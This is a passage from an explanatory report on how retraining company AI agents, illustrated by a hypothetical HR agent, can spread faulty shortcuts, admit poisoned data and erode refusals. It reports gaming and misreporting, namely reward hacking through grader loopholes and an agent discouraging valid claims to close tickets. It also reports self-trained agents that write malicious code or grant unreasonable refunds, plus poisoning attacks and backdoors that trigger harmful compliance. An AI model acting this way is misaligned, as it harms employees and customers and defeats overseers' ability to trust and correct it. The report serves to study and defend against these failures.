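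Penalising the agent for moving away from the starting model can slow reward hacking but can't distinguish it from useful learning. Suppose the agent has only two replies to a valid carry-over claim, and the starting model gives the discouraging one 1% of the time. As in the example of closed requests, that reply earns 0.25 more reward than the helpful one. If the penalty is *β* times the KL divergence, reward minus the penalty is highest when the odds of the discouraging reply are *e*<sup>0.25/*β*</sup> times their starting value.

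| *β* | Discouraging replies after full training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 60% |

A *β* of 0.5 nearly stops the bad habit, but it would also nearly stop a good new habit with the same reward advantage. Han and colleagues used a KL penalty and still got the repeated goodbyes. The penalty also doesn't correct faults in the starting model. If that model is already sycophantic, as the ones Yang and colleagues tested were, staying close to it preserves the sycophancy.

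## How an agent's own output and hostile input enter its next training round

An employee asks Wexcombe's HR agent how much leave she has left. The agent drafts a reply, an HR officer with 40 other drafts to check accepts it, and the ticket system saves it as the official answer. If Wexcombe later trains the agent on closed tickets, the agent will learn from its own draft. This is a feedback loop, in which an agent's behaviour affects the data it next learns from.

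A feedback loop can cause trouble even when the reward measures the right thing. Suppose a grader compares the agent's answer with the leave balance on file. That is a good test if someone in payroll worked out the balance. But if an earlier version of the agent entered the wrong balance, an agent that repeats the mistake will get full marks, and rewriting the grader won't help. An HR agent can have such a loop whether or not the AI Act's rule on feedback loops applies to it.

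### How a faulty shortcut spreads

Suppose the agent has two ways of answering the employee's question. The correct method subtracts both the leave she has taken and the leave she has booked for later in the year. A faulty shortcut subtracts only the leave she has taken, so it gives the wrong answer to anyone with a holiday booked. The shortcut also produces a shorter reply, and hurried officers accept 95% of its answers. They accept only 90% of the correct method's answers because they sometimes stop to question the longer calculation.

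The agent starts by using the shortcut in 5% of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 use it, and the officers accept on average 47.5 of those and 855 of the other 950. If each method's share in the next round equals its share of the accepted answers, the shortcut rises to 47.5 / 902.5, or 5.3%. After *t* rounds, the odds of the shortcut against the correct method are

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.95 / 0.90)<sup>*t*</sup>

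so they rise by 5.6% each round.

| Training rounds | Answers that use the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 40 | 31% |
| 55 | 51% |
| 100 | 92% |

The shortcut accounts for more than half of all answers after 55 rounds. At four rounds a day, close to Cursor's pace, this takes about two weeks. If Wexcombe tuned its agent once a year, it would take 55 years. A five-point difference in acceptance would have little effect in a single training run, but it has a large effect when the agent keeps learning from the results.

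The calculation assumes that the agent trains only on accepted answers and copies their mix exactly, and that acceptance rates stay constant. Real training could move faster or slower, depending on how much each round changes the weights. The officers might also become more careful once employees complain that their leave has run out early.

A little checking would stop the shortcut's growth. If auditors caught one in every 19 accepted shortcut answers and removed it from the training data, the effective acceptance rate would fall from 95% to 90%, and the shortcut would have no advantage. Removing slightly more of them would make the shortcut decline. But the auditors would have to recalculate the balance, because a shortcut answer looks reasonable when read.

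### What the tickets leave out and what they keep

The agent also influences which cases HR sees. Suppose 100 part-time employees ask to carry over leave. The agent forwards 20 requests to HR, which approves 18, and tells the other 80 employees that they don't qualify, although 60 of them do. The agent was right in 38 of the 100 cases, counting the 18 valid requests it forwarded and the 20 invalid ones it turned away. In the tickets, which cover only the cases HR reviewed, it was right 90% of the time.

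*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this kind of loop, in which a model's training or validation data depends on decisions based on its earlier predictions. Companies use validation data to check a model, so Wexcombe's tests could miss the same 60 employees as its training. To find them, the company could send HR a random sample of the requests the agent would reject. In a sample of 10, seven or eight requests would be valid on average.

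Old approvals can also teach an agent outdated rules. If Wexcombe raises its carry-over limit from five days to eight, it might still have 900 approved answers that say five. An agent that learns from positive feedback, as in Microsoft's vacation-policy example, may keep giving the old answer. Microsoft suggests uploading new data and updating the evaluation metrics as rules change, but Wexcombe would also have to remove the old approvals. Each training example needs a label showing which policy version it relies on, because sorting tickets by date would miss cases where an officer remembers the old limit and approves "five days" after the change.

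Training on model-written text can also make a model's output less varied. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023), an early study of this effect, used logic expressions because a program can check whether they are correct. The models kept producing correct expressions, but these became less varied. Adding fresh data slowed this decline but didn't stop it.

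For Wexcombe, the danger is that unusual requests disappear from the training data. A type of request that appears once in 1,000 tickets has a 67% chance of being absent from a random sample of 400. An agent trained on that sample may handle such requests badly. If it does, officers will reject more of those answers, leaving even fewer examples for the next round.

General tests may not reveal the damage in time. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports an experiment that repeatedly trained language models on model-written text. One test measured how unequally the models treated men and women when identifying people's occupations from short biographies. The gap generally widened before scores on a broad knowledge test fell significantly. In models trained on human-written text, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13. In one example, a biography became more generic and less faithful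 over the rounds as the model changed the person's institutions and qualifications.

### When repeated retraining settles

Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. The site shows the videos with the highest predictions more prominently, so people watch them longer.

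Let *D*(*θ*) be the data that results when a model with weights *θ* is in use. Retraining then chooses

*θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = the weights with the lowest average loss on *D*(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where the loss measures the model's error. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same weights again. The standard condition for reaching such a point is

*εL* / *γ* < 1

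Here *ε* measures how much the data shifts when the weights change, *L* measures how strongly the slope of the loss responds to that shift, and *γ* is the loss's minimum curvature. When the condition holds, each round makes a smaller change than the one before. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the condition as requiring that the loss be strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and that predictions influence the population only weakly.

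The loss of a large language model isn't shaped like a bowl, so this result doesn't guarantee that Wexcombe's agent will settle. The agent could also settle and still be wrong. In the leave example, an agent that always uses the shortcut is stable, because the accepted answers contain nothing else to learn.

Hardt shows that retraining can recover the truth even when the model's influence is strong, provided that something independent of the model also affects the data. Suppose the average outcome is

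*αf*\* + *βf*

where *f*\* is the independent part, such as a video's quality, and *f* is the model's current prediction. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by *β*. If *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.9, the stable point is *f*\* itself, and after 22 rounds less than a tenth of the original distance remains. So even if 90% of an outcome comes from the model's ranking and only 10% from quality, the model eventually learns quality.

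For language models, Hardt considers training data in which a share *λ* comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed, reliable source. The difference between the model and that source is multiplied by *λ* each round, so with *λ* at 0.9 it halves about every seven rounds. With *λ* at 1, the model stays the same because it relearns its own output. The HR agent still changes when it trains only on its own answers, because officers must approve those answers, a step missing from Hardt's analysis, and they accept one method more often than the other.

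Keeping all the old data makes the correction much slower. If a tenth of each new batch is reliable and the company never discards anything, the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to *t*<sup>−0.1</sup>, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Wexcombe could correct the agent much faster by retiring old tickets, though it might prefer to keep them all in case they prove useful.

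A company that retrains rarely also gets few chances to see how the loop behaves. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how many deployments are needed to reach stability, and notes that a platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats language-model systems that learn from their own use as a case of the same problem, and adds that uncertainty passes from one round to the next. If Wexcombe tuned annually, it would see only one round a year, so it could have thousands of tickets and still know very little about how the agent was changing from round to round.

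### Experiments with repeated training

Training an agent on its own output can improve it when the check on that output is reliable. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave a small Qwen3 model 1,000 tasks in each of three kinds of planning problem, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program discarded every incorrect plan. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct plan for each task and repeated the process. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many tasks in two kinds of problem and five times as many in the third. It also found longer plans than before.

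The researchers tested the model on the same tasks they used for training, so the results don't show how well it would do on new ones. But they also proved that supervised fine-tuning on selected outputs is a special case of reinforcement learning, in which the outputs someone keeps get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. So Wexcombe could unintentionally create a reward by training on accepted drafts. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a hidden reward could work against a model's safety training, and that a bias in the checker might build up over the rounds.

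Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, tested what happens when the selection reflects taste instead of correctness. They started with an image model that produced ten kinds of picture in roughly equal numbers. In each round it made 10,000 images, and a formula standing in for users chose 5,000 of them for training. With a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. With a preference for cats, the model's output shifted towards cats instead.

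The simulated users also began to prefer whatever the model was producing. Something similar could happen at Wexcombe if officers saw the shortcut so often that they came to regard it as the normal way to calculate leave. They would then accept it at a higher rate, and it would spread faster than in the table above.

When real images made up 90% of each training batch, all ten kinds stayed close to their original shares. The experiment used a strong preference and reported a single run for most settings, so it gives little evidence of how fast an agent trained on HR tickets would drift. But it supports Hardt's conclusion that outside data can keep a loop stable.

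Several agents can make the loop harder to control. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied models that train on each other's output as well as their own. In earlier theory, human selection reliably improves a single isolated model, but they found that with two models, more selection for one can leave it less aligned with its users' preferences. At Wexcombe, an HR agent might learn from summaries written by a payroll agent that had learned from HR's tickets, so checking only the HR agent's answers might not be enough.

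### Who can write to the training data

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish between harmful changes that arise from ordinary use and those that someone causes deliberately, and point out that both can lead to the same bad behaviour. In data poisoning, the deliberate kind, someone plants material in training data to change what a model learns. At Wexcombe, many people could do this without breaking into anything.

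| Who | What they write | How it could reach a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Requests, ratings, corrections | As practice tasks, rewards or example answers |
| Customers | Messages to the support desk | In support transcripts |
| Suppliers | Emails, price lists, manuals | In files that staff save |
| Authors of shared documents | Policies, guides, templates | In the snapshot, or in files the agent reads while practising |

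A haulage subcontractor might want the support agent to recommend it for urgent deliveries, and a group of drivers might want the HR agent to be more generous with overtime. Either could benefit without seeing Wexcombe's confidential data.

The compliance boundary offers little protection against poisoning because it controls where data is stored and who can read it, not who can write it. A supplier's email enters the tenant because Wexcombe wants to receive it. Copilot Tuning excludes files that the agent's intended users can't read, but a file that all 6,000 employees can read passes that test, even if hundreds of them can also edit it.

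In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a planted answer directly. Reinforcement learning is harder for an outsider to exploit because it strengthens what the agent itself writes. The planted text first has to influence an attempt, and the attempt then has to score well. If a hidden check reads the leave database and finds the wrong booking, the attempt scores 0, regardless of what led the agent to make that booking. The expected outcomes and the grader's instructions are therefore the most important files to protect, because if someone alters them, training will reward the wrong behaviour every time.

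### How little planted material can matter

A small amount of planted data can corrupt a model even when it trains on far more honest data. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this by training 72 models from scratch. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents worked on models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

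They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples that taught it to comply when a request contained a particular phrase. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. The model behaved normally without the phrase, so an ordinary test would have missed the attack.

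These results don't give Wexcombe a safe number of bad documents. The researchers tested a few simple behaviours and no agents, and a more complicated change might take a different number of documents. They didn't test reinforcement learning with a grader, or whether behaviours planted in early training would survive later safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the attack. Wexcombe would almost certainly notice 250 planted items among 400 practice tasks, but could easily miss them in a snapshot of 50,000 tickets and files.

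Hostile input can also enter training through user ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single ordinary user who could only write prompts and rate the replies. They trained models with 7 billion weights on 2,000 items of feedback, 200 of them from this user.

| What the user tried to change | Result |
|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal, in multiple-choice questions | The model chose it 65% of the time, up from 5% |
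| The same kind of claim, in open answers | The model mostly kept its original answer |
| An insecure way of writing code, in open answers | It appeared in 60% of answers |

In another test, which used false financial news, 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34%. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The results for open-ended answers matter more for an HR agent, because it writes its own replies. False facts appeared in those answers only with far more planted feedback. Even when planted feedback made up half of a 10,000-item dataset, it affected only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it something new. If so, a malicious employee could more easily make Wexcombe's agent more lenient about overtime than teach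 it an invented policy.

The experiment used preference training on open models, and commercial services may have protections that the researchers couldn't test. But a small company may be more exposed than a large service. If Wexcombe collected 18 positive ratings a week, one person who submitted 200 would add more than everyone else did in 11 weeks.

### Limiting what enters a training round

Labels of origin record where each training example came from. Wexcombe could mark whether an officer wrote an answer alone, edited the agent's draft or accepted it unchanged, and whether any part came from outside the company. The harness already records what the agent wrote, so most of the labelling can be automatic. If one supplier's documents turn out to be false, Wexcombe can also use the labels to remove them and retrain.

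Labels can't identify text that an officer pasted from another chatbot, or show whether an honest-looking source is safe. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless-looking model-written text, including stories and code, could give a model a targeted social bias without lowering its scores on standard ability tests. Someone who read every example might therefore approve the whole set. The paper recommends tracking where such data comes from as well as screening it, but offers no complete defence.

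The agent can learn from human work it didn't influence only if officers answer some requests before they see its draft. In the leave example, if officers never use the shortcut in these answers, the share of such answers in the training data determines how common the shortcut eventually becomes.

| Human work in each training round | Where the shortcut settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of answers |
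| 2% | 62% |
| 4% | 24% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0% |

The share of human-written answers needed in the training data depends on how strongly officers favour the shortcut. If they accepted only 70% of correct answers, Wexcombe would need a share above 26% to eliminate the shortcut. Officers may still have little to write, because the share is of the training data, not all requests. For a 10% share, they could write 60 answers and the company could add 540 of the agent's.

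Wexcombe could also save money by choosing the right cases. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four rarer kinds of image to stay above 8% of the model's output. Real images with equal numbers of every kind weren't enough when they made up half the training data. Real images that favoured the rare kinds met the goal with only a third of the training data, and cost about a third less than an equal mix that also met it. For an HR agent, officers might concentrate on part-time contracts and long absences. But human work can contain mistakes too, such as HR's old refusals of part-time employees.

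Caps on any one contributor's influence make poisoning harder. If Wexcombe counted at most five ratings per person in each round, a user would need 40 accounts to have the effect of 200 ratings. That is difficult in an HR system, where each account belongs to an employee, but much easier on a public support desk. The cap should be a fixed number rather than a percentage. In a set of 100,000 examples, a 1% cap would allow one contributor 1,000 examples, four times the number of planted documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment.

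A strict cap can also discard good data. One experienced officer may write a third of the useful corrections, and Wexcombe would want to keep more than five of them. It could set a higher limit for trusted staff and have a colleague review a sample of their work.

Delayed inclusion gives people time to find mistakes before they become training data. If Wexcombe held tickets back for six weeks, payroll would correct some of the wrong balances first. The delay would also slow the loop, because the agent could learn only from the output of versions at least six weeks old. If the shortcut still grew by the same amount each round, 55 rounds would take more than six years. Delay doesn't help with errors that nobody reports, such as when the agent talks an employee out of making a valid claim.

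Delay also undermines live-use training, which depends on recent data, but an annual tuning run loses little by waiting six weeks. Wexcombe could keep each ticket out of training until the next payroll run had tested it, and then leave out any ticket that relied on a policy the company had since replaced.

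## Whether training on narrow tasks weakens general safety behaviour

Wexcombe's 400 practice tasks are all about leave, but the model inside its HR agent can also write emails and code. Before tuning, it would probably refuse to write a message that tricks payroll staff into giving away their passwords. None of the practice tasks involves such a message, so training could weaken this refusal without lowering the agent's score.

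### Why practice on leave can affect refusals

As in the CodeBot example, the agent's skills and its refusals depend on the same weights. The weights that help it read a leave request also affect whether it writes malware when asked and whether it admits that a booking failed.

A simplified example shows how training on leave could change refusals. Suppose the logarithm of the odds that the agent complies with a request is the sum of its general willingness to help, which is the same for every request, and a number specific to that request. For the password message the sum is −3, so the agent complies 4.7% of the time. If training on leave raises the general willingness by 1, the agent will comply with 11.9% of such requests, and if it raises it by 2, with 26.9%. Real models are far more complicated, but they also use the same weights for many kinds of request.

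In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could erase a model's refusals, and that harmless fine-tuning could weaken them too. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) cites two later results. Guan and colleagues found that training on harmless but unusual examples can make a model misbehave. Xie and colleagues found that overfitting a model to as few as ten harmless examples can make it answer harmful requests.

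### Refusals after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in self-improving agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They call self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful results "misevolution". Their most detailed experiment on changes to a model's weights used Absolute-Zero, in which one model invents coding problems and then solves them. A program runs the code to check the answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct ones.

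They tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. They sent each model harmful requests with no tricks to get around its refusals, and a separate model judged the replies. The tests included 400 requests from HarmBench and about 21,000 from SALAD-Bench. The two coding models also received 160 requests for malicious code.

| Model | Safe replies, HarmBench | Safe replies, SALAD-Bench | Refused to write malicious code |
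|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

On a third test set, which had 300 harmful requests, the share of safe replies fell by between 2.7 and 11.6 percentage points. The smallest fall on HarmBench was 18 replies out of 400 and could be due to chance, but safety fell in all 14 comparisons. The worst result was on requests for malicious code, which were closest to the models' training tasks. The smaller coding model refused 50 of these 160 requests before training and one afterwards.

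Shao and colleagues also repeated the training for the two smaller models and ran HarmBench every 10 steps, up to step 200. Safety declined gradually. If a model lost seven points over 200 steps, only one or two of the 400 replies would change every 10 steps, so a company that compared each checkpoint only with the previous one could easily miss the trend.

The training data doesn't seem to have been the cause. The researchers examined the problems and solutions the models had generated and found ordinary coding tasks with nothing explicitly harmful in them.

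Tests of two other training methods also found declines in safety. AgentGen generates practice environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on the resulting trajectories. A Llama model with 70 billion weights behaved less safely on 2,000 agent safety tests after this training. SEAgent learns to use a computer through exercises of increasing difficulty. After training, it completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of 140 risky tasks, up from 39.5% before. In one task, a user asked the agent to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, but the trained agent edited the video.

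Greater skill could explain part of SEAgent's result. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, and an agent that finishes more tasks will also finish more harmful ones. But a judge model also rated SEAgent as intending unsafe actions more often in most categories, which skill alone wouldn't explain.

These experiments resemble company tuning in that the tasks were harmless and software graded most of them. But the four Qwen models had weak safeguards even before this training. Two were base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, and the coding models already complied with most requests for malicious code. Wexcombe would probably start from a finished assistant with stronger refusals. These models also largely generated their own practice tasks, while Wexcombe would choose the tasks and could include some that call for a refusal.

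### Agents whose weights stayed the same

Shao and colleagues found some of their largest declines in safety in agents whose weights never changed. One was a coding agent built on a Qwen3 model with 480 billion weights, which they gave a memory of strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code without the memory and 54.4% with it. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories only as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

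Memory could also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted a customer an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the experience. By round 60, it was behaving much less safely because it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings.

A program that redesigned an agent's workflow had a similar effect. The new workflow generated three answers and chose one, which improved results on programming tasks. But for malicious requests, the selection step sometimes chose a more complete and therefore more dangerous answer, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

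Agents built on eight leading models created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The researchers didn't compare this with the agents' earlier behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether experience had made them less safe.

Context adaptation therefore doesn't protect refusals by itself, but it makes the damage easier to undo, because deleting the memory leaves the original model with its original refusal rate.

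### How a narrow habit becomes a general one

Training a model on harmless tasks can weaken its refusals. Training that rewards misconduct may have much broader effects. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it behave badly in areas unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning could also lead to broader misconduct.

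Betley and colleagues knowingly collected bad examples, which Wexcombe would not do. Shao and colleagues stress this difference between emergent misalignment and their own experiments. Wexcombe's old tickets do contain two years of wrongful refusals to part-time employees, but these were honest mistakes that the model may not distinguish from ordinary policy, so it is unclear whether they would have a similar effect. Anthropic's case is closer to company tuning because nobody has to choose the bad examples. A loophole in the grader is enough, for instance if the agent can close tickets by discouraging valid claims.

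Pacchiardi and colleagues give emergent misalignment and ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins as two examples of "propensity cross-contamination", in which changing one tendency unintentionally alters another. The goblin habit was mostly harmless, but OpenAI could measure its spread unusually well. Responses from the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

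OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model's instructions told it to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI thinks the habit first spread during reinforcement learning, and that reusing the model's outputs in supervised fine-tuning could then reinforce it. It found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

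A verbal habit may spread more easily than a willingness to deceive people, so the case is weak evidence of how likely serious misconduct is. But it shows that a company can't rely on an instruction to keep a rewarded behaviour from spreading. If Wexcombe rewarded its agent for being firm with managers who file late, the agent might also become firmer with new employees.

### Why reinforcement learning may disturb less

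Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning damages a model's existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of versions with different settings, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with GRPO, and compared versions that had learned the new task equally well.

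After reinforcement learning, the models did almost as well as before on tests of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, but they did worse after supervised fine-tuning. The better the fine-tuned models had learned the new task, the more they had forgotten. The difference was greatest for mathematics. A robot control model showed the same pattern.

The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning moves the model a shorter distance. For example, suppose an agent answers a leave request in one of three ways:

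| Reply | Starting model | After keeping only its correct replies | After copying examples of the detailed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| Correct and detailed | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Wrong | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Both trained models are always correct. The one that learned from its own correct replies still prefers short replies by three to one. Its KL divergence from the starting model, the measure that KL penalties use, is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. For the model that copied detailed examples, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the models that are always correct, the one produced by keeping only the starting model's correct answers has the smallest divergence from it. They also prove, under certain mathematical conditions, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward leads to the correct model closest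 to the starting one.

The researchers tested this explanation on a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, measuring how well it still recognised pictures of clothing. The best predictor of forgetting was a KL divergence averaged over the starting model's outputs on the new task, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The usual version, averaged over the new model's outputs, explained 93%. In the language models, where both quantities were harder to measure, the best predictor explained 71%.

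Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers gave the digit network the correct labels that required it to change least. They also compared four training methods on science questions. The two that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting than the two that used answers from elsewhere, whether or not the method also trained on wrong answers. Lai and colleagues found the same advantage for reinforcement learning but attributed it to learning from wrong answers, which conflicts with this result.

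Wexcombe could also apply this to its supervised training by using correct replies from the current agent. These should change the agent less than replies written in an HR officer's very different style, though they would also bring the agent's own errors into training.

### Keeping skills without keeping refusals

Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test whether models refuse harmful requests, though one of their tests, on common misconceptions, measures a kind of truthfulness. They also say they don't know why larger shifts on a new task disrupt earlier abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

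Shao and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They took the correct solutions from an Absolute-Zero reinforcement learning run and used them to fine-tune the original coding model, which has 7 billion weights. The original model gave safe replies to 70.5% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning and 52.25% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced safe replies by less than half as much as supervised fine-tuning did, which fits the pattern in *RL's Razor*. This was one model on one test, and the researchers don't report whether the two trained versions were equally good at coding.

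A company can't use skill tests as a substitute for safety tests. After reinforcement learning, the same model's score rose from 54.0% to 72.6% on a mathematics test and from 19.9% to 31.7% on a programming test, but it had almost stopped refusing to write malicious code.

A small KL divergence on leave requests doesn't rule out a large change in the model's refusals either, because the model will refuse almost none of those requests.

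Narrow training doesn't always weaken refusals, but a model that refuses as often as before may still be less safe. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate stayed the same while the model revealed more private email addresses.

### Models that pass every test and fail after one update

Bakman and colleagues prove that black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, can't guarantee before training that the model will stay safe afterwards. They call a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a forbidden list, and robust to a set of training data if it stays aligned after one training step of any size on that data.

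Two tiny models show why the tests fail. Each multiplies its input by two weights. Both then take one training step of size 0.1 on an example with input 1 and correct answer 2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before training | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 10 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after one step | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.1 and 10.01 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 1.21 | 11.01 |

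Before training, the models give identical outputs for every input, so no black-box test can distinguish them. The same harmless training step then moves model A a little closer to 2 but takes model B far past it, because the change in each weight depends on the size of the other.

The weights of a large network can be rearranged in many ways without changing its outputs. Bakman and colleagues prove that, for any chosen data, however harmless, someone could arrange the weights so that one training step on that data would make the model give a chosen forbidden answer. In a workshop abstract on the same result, they add that a network with *h* units in the relevant layer can hide up to *h* − 1 such answers. Even unlimited testing of the outputs would not reveal them.

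They then built language models that behaved this way. In training, they simulated one update on 32 harmless examples of general instructions, and rewarded the model for answering safely before the update and harmfully after it. The ordinary model in the table is Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, and the figures show its safe replies to about 500 harmful requests.

| Model | Before the update | After one step on general instructions | After one step on mathematics |
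|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Built to fail | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |

The researchers built similar models that began to give false answers to trivia questions or reveal information they had supposedly forgotten. The hidden behaviour usually appeared after updates on similar data but mostly stayed hidden after updates on mathematics. The method didn't work when they tried to build models that would fail after a much smaller step.

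Someone has to create these models deliberately, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces them. They also argue that larger models can hide more misbehaviour, but their language-model experiment tested this by varying only the size of a LoRA adapter on a single model.

For Wexcombe, the result is mainly a reason to care where its starting model comes from and to test the tuned model itself. The ordinary Llama model's stability is not very reassuring, because a tuning run takes many more steps. An ordinary Mistral model with 7 billion weights was also less stable. One training step on mathematics reduced its share of safe replies to the same requests from 85.2% to 78.6%.

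### Protecting refusals during training

The most direct protection is to add safety tasks to the practice set. Wexcombe could write 40 requests that its agent should refuse, such as a request for a colleague's diagnosis, and give a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. It should also add similar but legitimate requests, such as an employee asking about her own sick leave. Otherwise, the agent may learn to refuse anything that mentions health.

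With GRPO, these tasks have no effect while the agent refuses every time. If the agent complies in one of eight attempts, that attempt has an advantage of −2.65, and training pushes strongly against it. Wexcombe should therefore keep these tasks even though the agent always succeeds at them, whereas ThinkingBox's researchers discarded such tasks. Training can still miss rare failures. If the agent complies 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only a 7.7% chance of including one.

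Repairing the model afterwards seems less reliable. Shao and colleagues trained one of the Absolute-Zero models on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers using DPO. The share of its replies on HarmBench that were safe rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering most of the drop from the original 64.0%. The repaired and original models differ by only five replies, so the repair may have been slightly better or worse than it looks.

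Both methods may protect only the kinds of behaviour the examples cover, so Wexcombe needs to keep some safety requests out of training.

Another approach is to limit how far the model can change during training. Limiting the size of the weight changes is a poor way to do this, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that size explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some large changes caused no forgetting, while some small ones did. A small LoRA adapter isn't necessarily safe either. Bakman and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues in which deliberate low-rank changes, the kind an adapter makes, broke a model's safety training.

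It makes more sense to limit changes in what the model writes. A KL penalty does this, but normally only on the practice tasks. Wexcombe could also compare the starting and tuned models on a few hundred harmful requests and penalise any shift there. Shenfeld and colleagues consider it infeasible to measure the shift on everything a large model could do before tuning, but a company can measure it on a short list of refusals it cares about. They also saw little forgetting in reinforcement learning without any KL penalty, so removing the penalty, as Chan and colleagues recommend, may harm general skills less than expected. It is still unclear how removing it affects refusals.

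Researchers have also tried to make safety training resistant to later changes. According to Bakman and colleagues, Qi and colleagues tested several of these defences in 2025 and found that attackers could get around them by adapting their methods. The defences might still help a company that only wants to prevent accidental damage, which Qi and colleagues did not test.

A company can also change the instructions for the practice tasks. Suppose Wexcombe's simulated ticket system has a known loophole that lets the agent close a request without checking the balance, and the company can't fix it before the run. If Wexcombe tells the agent to follow every HR rule, each rewarded use of the loophole also rewards disobedience, and the agent might learn to ignore rules whenever breaking them earns a reward. If Wexcombe instead tells the agent that skipping the check is acceptable in this exercise,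 the same action is no longer disobedient, so training is less likely to encourage misconduct elsewhere. Anthropic tried this approach in its study of production reinforcement learning.

Changing the instructions doesn't remove the shortcut. The goblins spread to conversations without the Nerdy instructions, and an agent that learned to skip the balance check with permission might also skip it without permission. Wexcombe should fix the loophole when it can and use this wording only for shortcuts it can't yet prevent. It would then have to test the agent under its normal instructions for the shortcut and for dishonesty in unrelated tasks.

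## Whether testing and rollback can keep up with an agent that changes

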